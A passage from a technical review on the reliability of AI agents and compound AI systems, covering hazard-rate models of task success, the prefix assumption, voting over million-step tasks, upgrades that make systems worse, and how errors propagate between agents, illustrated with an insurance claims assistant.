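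A constant hazard rate did not fit the human results. People completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, which would predict 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also pointed out a less interesting possibility, that the human data mixed people of different ability.

Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, on the same kind of data:

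success rate at length t = exp(−(t/c)^κ)

The constant c sets the scale, and κ describes how the hazard rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Better models had lower hazard rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

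This led Ord to conclude in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a half-life after all. On this view, an agent that has got through the first part of a task is less likely to fail in the next part.

The choice of curve matters a lot to an insurer. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 12 hours. Its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes with a constant hazard rate, but 37 seconds with a Weibull curve and κ at 0.6. METR uses a log-logistic curve, which Ord reports puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher than the Weibull curve does. The data don't clearly favor either curve, since each fitted better for seven of the 14 language models in Hamilton's comparison.

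METR has described similar problems closer to the middle of the curve. METR (2026) explains that because its curve has only two parameters, an agent that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower estimated 80% horizon. In a later note on modelling choices, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

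Human completion time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a problem for any hazard rate per human minute, because an extra minute does not always add the same amount of difficulty.

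### Falling risk or a mix of tasks?

A more basic objection is that METR's short and long tasks are different tasks, so nobody has observed the hazard rate falling during any one of them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard rate never falls within any task.

For example, suppose half of an insurer's claims are straightforward and the agent fails on 0.1% of their steps, while the other half are awkward and it fails on 1.9%. Within each claim, the hazard rate is constant. Across all claims, the agent fails on 1% of first steps. By step 100, most of the awkward claims have gone wrong, and the failure rate among the surviving claims is about 0.35%. By step 300 it is close to 0.1%. The combined rate falls only because the awkward claims drop out, but an analyst who saw only the combined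 curve would conclude that the agent gets safer as it goes on.

The mixture also makes the formula's forecast too low. The agent's average success rate per step is 99%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 0.7% of 500-step claims. It actually completes 30%, nearly all of them straightforward.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao makes it precise. If tasks can differ in difficulty in any way, and a Weibull curve fits METR's data with a κ below 1, then κ within a task could be the fitted value or anything higher. In one simulation, tasks varied in difficulty and the hazard rate within each task was constant (κ = 1), but the fitted κ was 0.53. Hamilton's estimates are therefore compatible with a risk that falls (κ < 1), stays constant (κ = 1) or rises (κ > 1) during a task, and a larger set of tasks would not show which is correct.

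### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once can help show whether some tasks are harder than others. Agent benchmarks use pass^k to mean the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. In the example, the agent completes 52.6% of 100-step claims. If every claim were equally hard, two runs of the same claim would both succeed 28% of the time (0.526²). Because difficulty varies, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, they both succeed 42% of the time.

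Zhao turns this into a measurement of κ. The model behind it lets tasks differ in difficulty but assumes that the hazard rate has the same shape in all of them:

chance that two runs both succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/κ) · t

If the hazard rate is constant, two runs of 100 steps carry the same risk as one run of 200, and in the example the agent does complete 42% of 200-step claims. If the hazard rate falls during a task, the second 100 steps are safer than the first, so a single run has to be longer than 200 steps to be as risky as two runs of 100. If the hazard rate rises, a single run shorter than 200 steps is as risky as the two.

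Zhao applied this method to two sets of METR's published runs. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence that the hazard rate falls. For the best models, the typical multiplier was about 1.4 in the newer set and 1.3 in the older one, below the 2 that a constant rate would give, which suggests that the rate rises. The evidence for a rise is fragile. When Zhao used only the tasks in the newer set with measured human times, none of the ten best models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Runs that METR launched together may have shared an infrastructure fault, which would make their results agree more often and a rising rate more likely to appear. Comparing only runs from different batches avoids this problem, and it showed a clear rise for all five of the best models in the older set and for three of the five that Zhao could test in the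 newer one.

Repeated runs also show how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on a given task, which a single run cannot show. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's agents either succeeded in every run of a task or failed in every run 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An insurer with an agent like this gains little from rerunning a failed claim, but can be fairly confident about a kind of claim that the agent has handled successfully several times.

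### The prefix assumption

Even with repeated runs, κ shows how risk changes during a task only if what Zhao calls the prefix assumption holds. Under this assumption, the first part of a long task is exactly as hard as it would be if the task ended there. If longer tasks are harder from the beginning, success falls faster with length, and risk appears to rise during the task even if it doesn't.

Researchers usually can't detect a false prefix assumption from final results alone, because as long as success rates fall with length, they can fit a single survival curve to them and treat every short task as the start of a longer one. To test the assumption, they have to record whether a run is still correct at a fixed point along the way, preferably in the same task at two different lengths.

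Zhao did this in four experiments, fixing the main tests in advance. Each task was a chain of small calculations. The prompt gave a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and at each step the model multiplied its latest result by the next number in one list and added the next number from the other. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. Each experiment used 100 new chains, and the model attempted each chain eight times at each length. The table shows how much less often the model got the shared steps right when they were the first half of a longer task. The second experiment appears twice because Zhao ran it with two settings.

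| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Loss on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, pilot's settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

The assumption failed every time. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. With recommended settings, the extra errors came late in the first 24 steps. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when another 24 steps followed.

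Most of Qwen3-8B's loss of accuracy seems to come from the longer lists. In the third experiment, Zhao gave the model 48-step lists but asked for only the first 24 results. The longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although they added just 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more steps made little difference to that model. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss, and asking for more steps also lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues found something similar with prompts that contain several unrelated tasks, but here the model wrote more per step as the chain grew, rather than less.

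A forecast from the short tasks would have been far too optimistic. In the pilot, 87% of 24-step runs were completely correct, and squaring this predicts 76% for 48 steps. Zhao's published figures imply that the true rate was at most 22%. Within the same runs, errors were also more likely in the second half than in the first, and this comparison does not need the prefix assumption. But when Zhao asked for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the error rate fell to about that of a short task.

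The experiments cover two open models and one artificial task that involves no tools or decisions. They show that the prefix assumption can fail, but nobody knows how badly it fails for METR's tasks. It might well fail for the claims assistant if a complicated claim comes with a long file that the agent has to search from the first step. The insurer could check this by recording whether the agent has the right facts and policy clause at a fixed point in both short and long versions of the same claims.

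### A million steps without an error

The longest error-free run in this literature relied on starting each part of the task afresh from a correct intermediate result. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Without correction, the model would have to make fewer than one error per 1.5 million moves to have a 50% chance of finishing.

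Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh call of the model. The prompt contained the rule for choosing the next move, the current position and the previous move, and nothing else from the history. Self-conditioning could not occur, because no call received a record of earlier mistakes, and the prompt did not grow as the task went on. For each move, the system called the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, which they regarded as signs of confused reasoning.

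Suppose each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by d votes is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

If each call is correct 99% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. Each vote added to the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. A lead of four takes slightly more than four calls per move on average.

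This seems to conflict with the running-sum experiments, in which Sinha and colleagues found that voting at every turn helped only slightly. A likely reason is that their voters tended to make the same mistakes, because they all read the same growing conversation, including any earlier errors, and had to answer without written reasoning.

The method works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. If the model were right only 40% of the time on one of the million moves, and its wrong answers agreed, voting until one answer led by three would choose that move correctly 23% of the time, so the whole run would succeed at most 23% of the time. In a separate pilot on the Tower of Hanoi, Zhao found that failures concentrated on one systematic error, which is the kind of mistake that voting doesn't correct.

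A designer must also be able to divide the task into small steps in advance. Each step must depend only on a short, complete description of the current state, and a program must be able to tell whether two answers are the same. The Tower of Hanoi meets these conditions so well that an ordinary program can solve it without a language model. Some parts of a claim, such as copying the amounts from a hundred receipts, also meet them. Deciding whether a leak was sudden or gradual is different, because the evidence may be scattered across the whole file and several calls may misread it in the same way.

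## Can improving one component make the system worse?

The formulas for combining success rates assume a coherent structure, in which a better component never makes the system worse. Some real systems violate this assumption because a later component may rely on an earlier one's mistakes or do badly with correct inputs that it has rarely received.

### Repairing a captioning system by hand

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studies a system that captions photographs using three machine-learning components. A visual detector selects words that fit the photograph from a vocabulary of 1,000 and gives each a score. A language model, which has no access to the photograph, turns these words into the 500 most likely captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

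Building a better detector to test whether it would help takes a lot of engineering work, so Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to simulate improved components by correcting the existing components' outputs. For 1,000 photographs, workers removed wrong words from the detector's lists and added missing ones. They also removed clumsy or nonsensical captions from the language model's output and picked the best of the reranker's top ten. After each kind of correction, the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and workers rated the final captions from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it a 4 or 5.

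| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help more than improvements to the reranker. These gains measure what a nearly perfect component would add, as does the improvement potential that engineers calculate alongside Birnbaum importance, but they come from an experiment and don't require an assumption about independence. A real upgrade would usually be less complete, and developers could simulate one by applying only some of the corrections. Correcting and rating everything cost at most $1,850.

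Correcting both the objects and the activities in the detector's lists raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 68.0%. Correcting only the objects raised it further, to 69.1%, while correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1%. Correcting the activities therefore reduced the number of satisfactory captions by 11 per 1,000 photographs when the objects were also corrected, and by 7 when they were not. These losses could be chance, but individual photographs show how a correct fix can do harm.

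One photograph shows a keyboard and a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector wrongly listed "computer", with a score of 0.91, and gave "glasses" only 0.63. The resulting caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". Workers removed "computer", and the correct words all received the full score of 1. The system then produced a worse caption, in which a person wore the glasses and held the bear. The language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, so it added a person to wear them. The model probably had this weakness before the fix, but it did no damage while "glasses" had a low score and could be left out of the caption. Nushi and colleagues call this kind of decline after a fix non-monotonic error.

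### Why one run doesn't show which component is to blame

For another photograph, which showed no blender, the system wrote "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model then used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. Improving any one of the three might have prevented the error. Nushi and colleagues describe such components as entangled, because how well each one performs depends on what the others do.

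A record of the run shows what each component produced, but blaming a component requires knowing what would have happened if its output had been different. To find out, someone has to correct that output and rerun the rest of the system.

Correcting one component at a time may not be enough either. Suppose the claims assistant's document reader misreads the date on a claim from last year, and its retrieval service ignores dates and always returns this year's policy. The payment stays wrong if only the reader is corrected, because the service still ignores the date, or if only the service is corrected, because it then searches with the wrong date. Correcting both gives the right payment, so someone who tested each correction separately would wrongly conclude that neither component was at fault.

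Each of the three components can be corrected or left alone, which gives eight combinations. Nushi and colleagues report all but the three in which exactly two components are corrected. Averaged over all photographs, the gains from correcting each component alone add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1-point gain from correcting all three together.

### Self-defeating improvements

Nushi and colleagues did not retrain the other components after each fix. A language model trained on correct word lists might have handled the teddy bear better. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked in *Fixes That Fail* whether an improvement can do harm even after retraining. They call an improvement self-defeating if the new model does better than the old one on its own test but makes at least one downstream model worse, even after developers retrain the downstream models to work with it.

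For one upstream model that feeds one downstream model, they split the downstream model's expected loss into three parts:

downstream loss − lowest possible loss = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

The upstream error is the loss that would remain even with the best possible downstream model, because the upstream output lacks information the task needs. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs almost identically. A downstream model that identifies dog breeds would then receive less of the information it needs to tell them apart.

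The approximation error arises because developers choose a limited type of downstream model. A downstream model that can only separate two classes with a straight line may do worse when more accurate inputs form a pattern that only a curve can separate. The estimation error comes from training on limited data. A better upstream model may require a more complicated downstream rule, which takes more examples to learn.

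When an upgrade makes the downstream model worse, at least one of these errors must have grown. With two upstream models, part of the upstream error is a compatibility error, which depends on how well the two models complement each other. Suppose 80% of fraudulent claims involve forged receipts and 20% are duplicates of earlier claims. One detector catches all the duplicates and nothing else, and another does the same for forgeries. An assistant that flags any claim flagged by either detector catches every fraud. The insurer then replaces the duplicate detector with one that catches all the forgeries but no duplicates. The new detector catches 80% of frauds, up from 20%, but the share the assistant catches falls from 100% to 80%. Retraining the step that combines the two detectors can't help, because neither detector responds to duplicates any more.

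### Cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues also tested a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears in slightly different positions in the two images, and the size of this shift, called the disparity, gives its distance:

distance = C ÷ disparity

The constant C depends on the cameras. One model estimates the disparity at every pixel, and a fixed procedure converts the estimates into a cloud of points in space. Two separate models use the points and the images to detect cars and pedestrians.

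The researchers trained the original disparity model to minimise errors in distance, and its replacement to minimise errors in disparity. Because the test also measured disparity error, the replacement did better, averaging 1.21 compared with 1.28 for the original. The researchers retrained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, for each disparity model. The table gives the detectors' 3D average precision in percent.

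| Task | Detector | With original disparity model | With improved disparity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | Point-RCNN | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | Frustum PointNet | 44.1 | 46.1 |

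The loss on cars probably occurred because the same disparity error causes a larger distance error at long range. Suppose C is 400, with disparity in pixels and distance in metres. A car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and a one-pixel error shifts its estimated distance by about a quarter of a metre. A car 40 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels, and the same error shifts its estimated distance by about 4 metres. The original model had learned to be accurate for distant objects. The replacement had a lower disparity error within 20 metres but a higher one beyond that, and most cars were relatively far away. Its test therefore favoured a model that was less accurate at the distances of most cars, which is a case of upstream error.

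The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the replacement disparity model was more accurate, but Point-RCNN still lost almost 7 points. The researchers had trained the detectors on pedestrians at all distances, and noisier data on distant people probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained on nearby pedestrians only, both detectors did better with the replacement than with the original. Frustum PointNet achieved the best pedestrian result in the table, while Point-RCNN only returned to about its score before the replacement.

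### Weak specifications and feature interaction

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) traces these problems to the lack of specifications for learned models. It compares the captioning system with a program that computes taxes. Tax rules determine each taxpayer's correct income and deductions, so an engineer can check each component against its rule and find the faulty one. Correcting an overstated income can still make a tax return worse if the error had been cancelling out an overstated deduction, but the rules would show that the deduction was the remaining fault. Nobody can write down a rule that gives the correct caption for a list of words, which is why developers use machine learning for this kind of task.

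Ordinary software has a similar problem, called feature interaction, in which features that work separately conflict when combined. Telephone engineers encountered it in the early 1990s, when call forwarding and call waiting were both set to handle the same call to a busy line. Kästner and colleagues also describe two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the code "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiling face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather code, and the weather plugin no longer recognises the code.

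Engineers deal with such conflicts by keeping features apart or by setting a rule in advance for resolving them. A self-driving car, for example, can use the lowest of the speeds it gets from its map, cruise control and emergency braking. Kästner and colleagues add that dividing a system into components usually works, even when the division is imperfect. Most WordPress plugins, for instance, run together without trouble.

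Something like feature interaction also occurs in language-model agents. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a model: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own work. On questions that require combining facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five additions, averaged over ten runs. Adding reflection to tools lowered this small model's score by 0.072 but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score by the same amount. For Claude Haiku 4.5, every combination that Liu tried scored about the same. The harm seems to shrink as models improve, although a limit of 256 tokens per step may have disadvantaged the more elaborate combinations.

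### Better retrieval and worse answers

Many language-model systems have a retriever that finds passages and a generator that writes an answer from them. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) built such a system to answer questions about AI policy from 947 documents. They trained the retriever on examples from AI policy and the generator, Mistral 7B, on human preferences between answers. They measured answer accuracy on 300 questions with each combination of original and tuned components.

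| | Original generator | Tuned generator |
|---|---|---|
| Original retriever | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Tuned retriever | 0.580 | 0.559 |

Tuning raised a standard retrieval score from 0.64 to as much as 0.75. This score is higher when the first relevant passage appears nearer the top of the results. The generator also became slightly more faithful to the passages it received. Yet the system with both tuned components was the least accurate of the four, and less accurate than the original generator without retrieval (0.581). With only 300 questions, some of these differences could be due to chance.

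When questions concerned policies missing from the collection, the retriever returned related but outdated documents, and the generator used them as evidence and gave confident wrong answers. Whether the tuned retriever was better also depends on how many passages the generator reads, because the share of relevant passages among the retriever's first 20 results fell from 59% to about 50%.

*RAGExplorer* (2026) describes a similar case. A system with large models for searching and reranking answered 55% of questions correctly, while one with small models for both answered 59%. The larger search model retrieved more passages that resembled the right one but did not contain the answer, and the reranker often put them first.

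Improvements can also overlap without doing harm. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) measured three changes to a retrieval pipeline separately. The separate gains in the ranking of results added up to 47%, but a pipeline with all three changes improved by only 17%, perhaps partly because the new reranker already filtered out many of the passages that another change was meant to deal with. For faithfulness, the separate gains added up to 28%, and the best full pipeline improved by 32%. Interactions between pairs of components explained less than a fifth of the variation in faithfulness, the threshold Levy and colleagues had planned to test. There is therefore no fixed discount for combining improvements, since the combined gain can fall short of the sum on one measure and exceed it on another.

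### Replacing the language model

Companies often have to replace a model whether or not the new one would improve their system. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that suppliers withdraw models about every 12 months. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affected Tursio, a search product that makes 33 model calls for an average query. With prompts written for GPT-4-32k, Tursio passed all its tests on that model, 98% on the newer GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and left out steps that the older model had inferred. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added messages that the next program couldn't read. The comparison favours the old model because the developers had adjusted the prompts to it.

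An upgrade that raises the average score can still make some answers worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a change in a question's success rate as reliable if it was at least 20 percentage points and statistically significant. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.5's average score was 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4's, but it did reliably better on 11.3% of questions and reliably worse on 8.3%. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong, so answers on an easier workload would probably change less.

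The score on the same test fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Almost all of the drop disappeared when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice any decline, but a claims assistant whose calculator needs an exact format could start to fail.

The effect of replacing a model also depends on the agent's harness, the software that gives the model its tools, manages what it can read and returns error messages. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 configurations of models, harnesses and benchmarks. The table shows how many of 63 difficult command-line tasks two of the models completed in each of four harnesses.

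| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Effect of switching to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | −5 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | +8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | +11 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | +19 |

The loss of five tasks in OpenHands could be chance, but the gain of 19 in PI is much too large to be. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs in PI got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most commands, so it does well without a default one. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

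Upgrading one component sometimes barely changes the system's performance. *PEAR* (2025) tested systems in which one model planned a task and another carried it out. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner limited the system's score to about 30%, whether the second model was also Gemini 2.0 Flash or the newer 2.5 Flash.

### Do upgrades usually help?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that improving an upstream model often improves the models downstream. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) assumes, to simplify its analysis, that a better module never makes the system or the other modules worse. This assumption lets a designer improve one module at a time, but it failed in the captioning system, the stereo cameras and the AI policy system.

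Good evidence supports the weaker claim that upgrades help on average. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a query, keeping the prompts fixed. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's, so the upgrade gained more correct judgements than it lost. With another prompt, upgrades lost far more correct judgements for nearly all families of models.

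In retrieval systems, *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that better retrieval generally goes with better answers, except on questions about public health. *IRB* (2026) recommends improving the retriever before the generator, because leading models answered well when they received the right documents and often declined to answer when they did not. Mathur and colleagues may have had a different result because their 7-billion-parameter generator accepted outdated documents as evidence.

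Results are mixed on whether a harness built for one model helps others. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex raised the scores of all six other models tested by 4 to 23 percentage points. But in *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for one model raised a second model's success rate on software-security tasks by 24.5 points and lowered a third model's by 12.2.

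### What retraining can and can't repair

Retraining the downstream model helps when the upgraded component's output still contains what that model needs. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) separates the best result a harness allows from the loss caused by a mismatch between harness and model. In one example, a new harness slightly raised the best possible result but increased the loss from mismatch by about ten times as much, so the unchanged model did worse. Training the model with the new harness reduced the mismatch, and the system then did better than before the change.

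In Wu and colleagues' terms, more training data can reduce estimation error, and a more flexible downstream model can reduce approximation error. Neither can restore information that the upstream model no longer provides. Joint training might restore it, because it adjusts the upstream model based on errors in the final result. In the stereo system, for example, the car detector's errors could train the disparity model to give more weight to distant objects.

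Joint training is often impossible, though. A cloud supplier may own one of the models, or the parts may run on incompatible software. Some models, such as certain decision trees, can't learn from error signals passed back through the system. One upstream model may supply hundreds of others that have conflicting requirements, so training it for the car detector makes it worse for another model.

A company that can't retrain a model it buys can still rewrite the prompts. Tripathi and colleagues got Tursio to pass every test again on GPT-4.1 by spelling out the required format and the steps that the older model had inferred. Passing the tests that guided the rewriting is weak evidence that the system will handle other requests, so they also collected 110 questions based on customers' real use for testing future models.

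Developers can't easily predict which requests will get worse answers after an upgrade. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the best warning sign varied with the task, and that combining signals rarely beat the best single one. Developers can instead run the old and new versions several times on the same requests. Xu and Wu cite a study of small open models in which comparing one answer from each version missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

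## How do errors spread between components, and when does checking stop them?

An error in one component affects the final result only if the later components let it through. Suppose a customer claims $1,350 for a repair and the insurer's document reader misreads the amount as $1,850. If the calculator uses the wrong figure, the customer gets $500 too much. If the policy caps such repairs at $1,500, the customer gets only $150 too much. Or a later agent may compare the figure with the builder's invoice and correct it.

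A later agent can also spoil a correct input. The reader may extract $1,350 correctly, and an agent that misunderstands the invoice may replace it with $1,850. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this wrong override from propagating an upstream error and from correcting one. An error propagates when one component's wrong output causes or changes errors in later components. A wrong override is a new error because the input was right, although the customer gets the same wrong payment.

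### A calculation with two agents

Suppose the first agent is wrong on 10% of claims. The second agent passes on 70% of the wrong results unchanged, turns 10% into different wrong results and corrects the other 20%. It also overrides 3% of the right results.

| First agent | What the second agent does | Share of all claims | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Passes the error on | 7.0% | Wrong |
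| Wrong | Changes it into another error | 1.0% | Wrong |
| Wrong | Corrects it | 2.0% | Right |
| Right | Overrides it | 2.7% | Wrong |
| Right | Keeps it | 87.3% | Right |

The second agent corrects 20 claims in every 1,000 but introduces errors into 27, so it raises the final error rate slightly, to 10.7%. The product rule would give 12.7%, because it assumes that no upstream error gets corrected.

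Let e be the first agent's error rate, c the chance that the second agent corrects a wrong result and w the chance that it overrides a right one. Then

final error rate = e · (1 − c) + (1 − e) · w

The second agent lowers the error rate only if e is greater than w ÷ (c + w), which is 13% with the figures above. It would therefore help after a first agent that is wrong 30% of the time, reducing the error rate to 26.1%, but would increase errors after one that is wrong 10% of the time.

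*Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026) reports an experiment in which two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answered multiple-choice questions separately. Each then read the other's reasoning and could revise its answer. The published percentages imply the following numbers of questions.

| Subject | Model revising its answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
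|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Phi-3 | 20 of 23 | 1 of 35 |
| Cybersecurity | Gemma-2 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 51 |
| Machine learning | Phi-3 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 104 |
| Machine learning | Gemma-2 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 105 |
| Networking | Phi-3 | 11 of 16 | 3 of 82 |
| Networking | Gemma-2 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 89 |

Phi-3, the weaker model, gained 31 right answers over the three subjects, while Gemma-2 gained four. On networking, Gemma-2 lost more right answers than it gained, as the formula predicts. It corrected 56% of its errors and overturned 6.7% of its right answers. At those rates, it would have gained more right answers than it lost only if its original error rate had been above the threshold of 10.8%, and that rate was 9.2%.

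Sakib and Das then had a third model, Llama 3.2, read everything and choose the final answer. This raised accuracy on cybersecurity to 94.8%, above either of the first two models' revised answers. On networking it reached 88.8%, below the 90.8% that Gemma-2 had scored alone. These sets have only 58 to 110 questions each, so differences of one or two answers could be due to chance.

### Injecting errors on purpose

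A tester can learn how a system responds to errors by inserting some and seeing where they spread. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method based on this idea, called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). For a team of language-model agents, REPA uses measurements of each agent's response to predict how much an inserted error will change the team's final answer.

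The researchers start by running the team on a question, then run it again with the same settings and a small error in the text, such as a changed date. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs at every agent's input and output. It scores the differences in factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task, each from 0 to 1.

Yu and colleagues use these scores to fit two maps for each agent. The input map estimates how much the injected error and the altered messages from earlier agents change what the agent reads. The response map estimates how much a change in what the agent reads changes what it writes. An agent that usually ignores or repairs injected errors has small numbers in its response map.

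The last step joins the maps in the order the agents work. In an example with a single scale and three agents, A, B and C, a tester injects an error that changes A's input by 0.5. A's response is 0.9, so its output changes by 0.45. B reads only A's message and has a response of 0.5, so its output changes by 0.225. C weights A's message by 0.4 and B's by 0.6, so its input changes by 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.225, or 0.315. C's response is 0.8, so its final answer changes by about 0.25, half the injected change.

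With four scales, each of these numbers becomes a small matrix, which lets an error of one kind cause an error of another. For the whole workflow,

predicted change in the final answer = C · (I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ) · M · B · z

Here z is the injected change, B describes how it enters the agents' inputs, and M contains the agents' response maps. W carries a change from one agent's output to the next's, so Wᵏ covers all routes with k handovers, and I covers routes with none. L is the number of handovers on the longest route, and C picks out the final answer. If agents work in several rounds, each round counts as a new set of agents, so no route loops endlessly.

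#### How well the prediction works

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require combining facts from several documents, using three Qwen models and six workflows, including debates, votes and hierarchies. REPA's predictions of how strongly the final answer would respond to an injected error had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured responses across experimental conditions. The average was 0.47 for a direct regression, which predicts the final change from the injected change without using data from the agents in between.

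Part of that advantage probably comes from how the comparison was set up. The direct regression uses one formula for each workflow regardless of where the error enters, while REPA accounts for the entry point, which greatly affects accuracy. When every agent that read the shared input received the same false information, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. A regression with a separate formula for each entry point would have been a stronger baseline.

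REPA is much better at ranking responses than at estimating their size. Its average error was 0.23 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the direct regression. On a wider set of ten subjects, its rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and its average errors from 0.02 to 0.49. In the prediction experiments, the observer was given a description of the intended error and told to ignore it, but the description may still have influenced its scores.

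A more basic limit is that REPA predicts how sensitive a system is to injected errors, not how often it fails. An insurer could learn that a misread date affects the settlement more than a misread address, but would still need to know how often the reader misreads dates. The scores also measure changes in content, and a changed letter may still state the right payment. REPA predicts no change when no error is injected, so it leaves out the mistakes that agents make with correct inputs. In the two-agent formula, these are the wrong overrides, which caused a quarter of the final errors in the example.

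#### Finding the agent to repair

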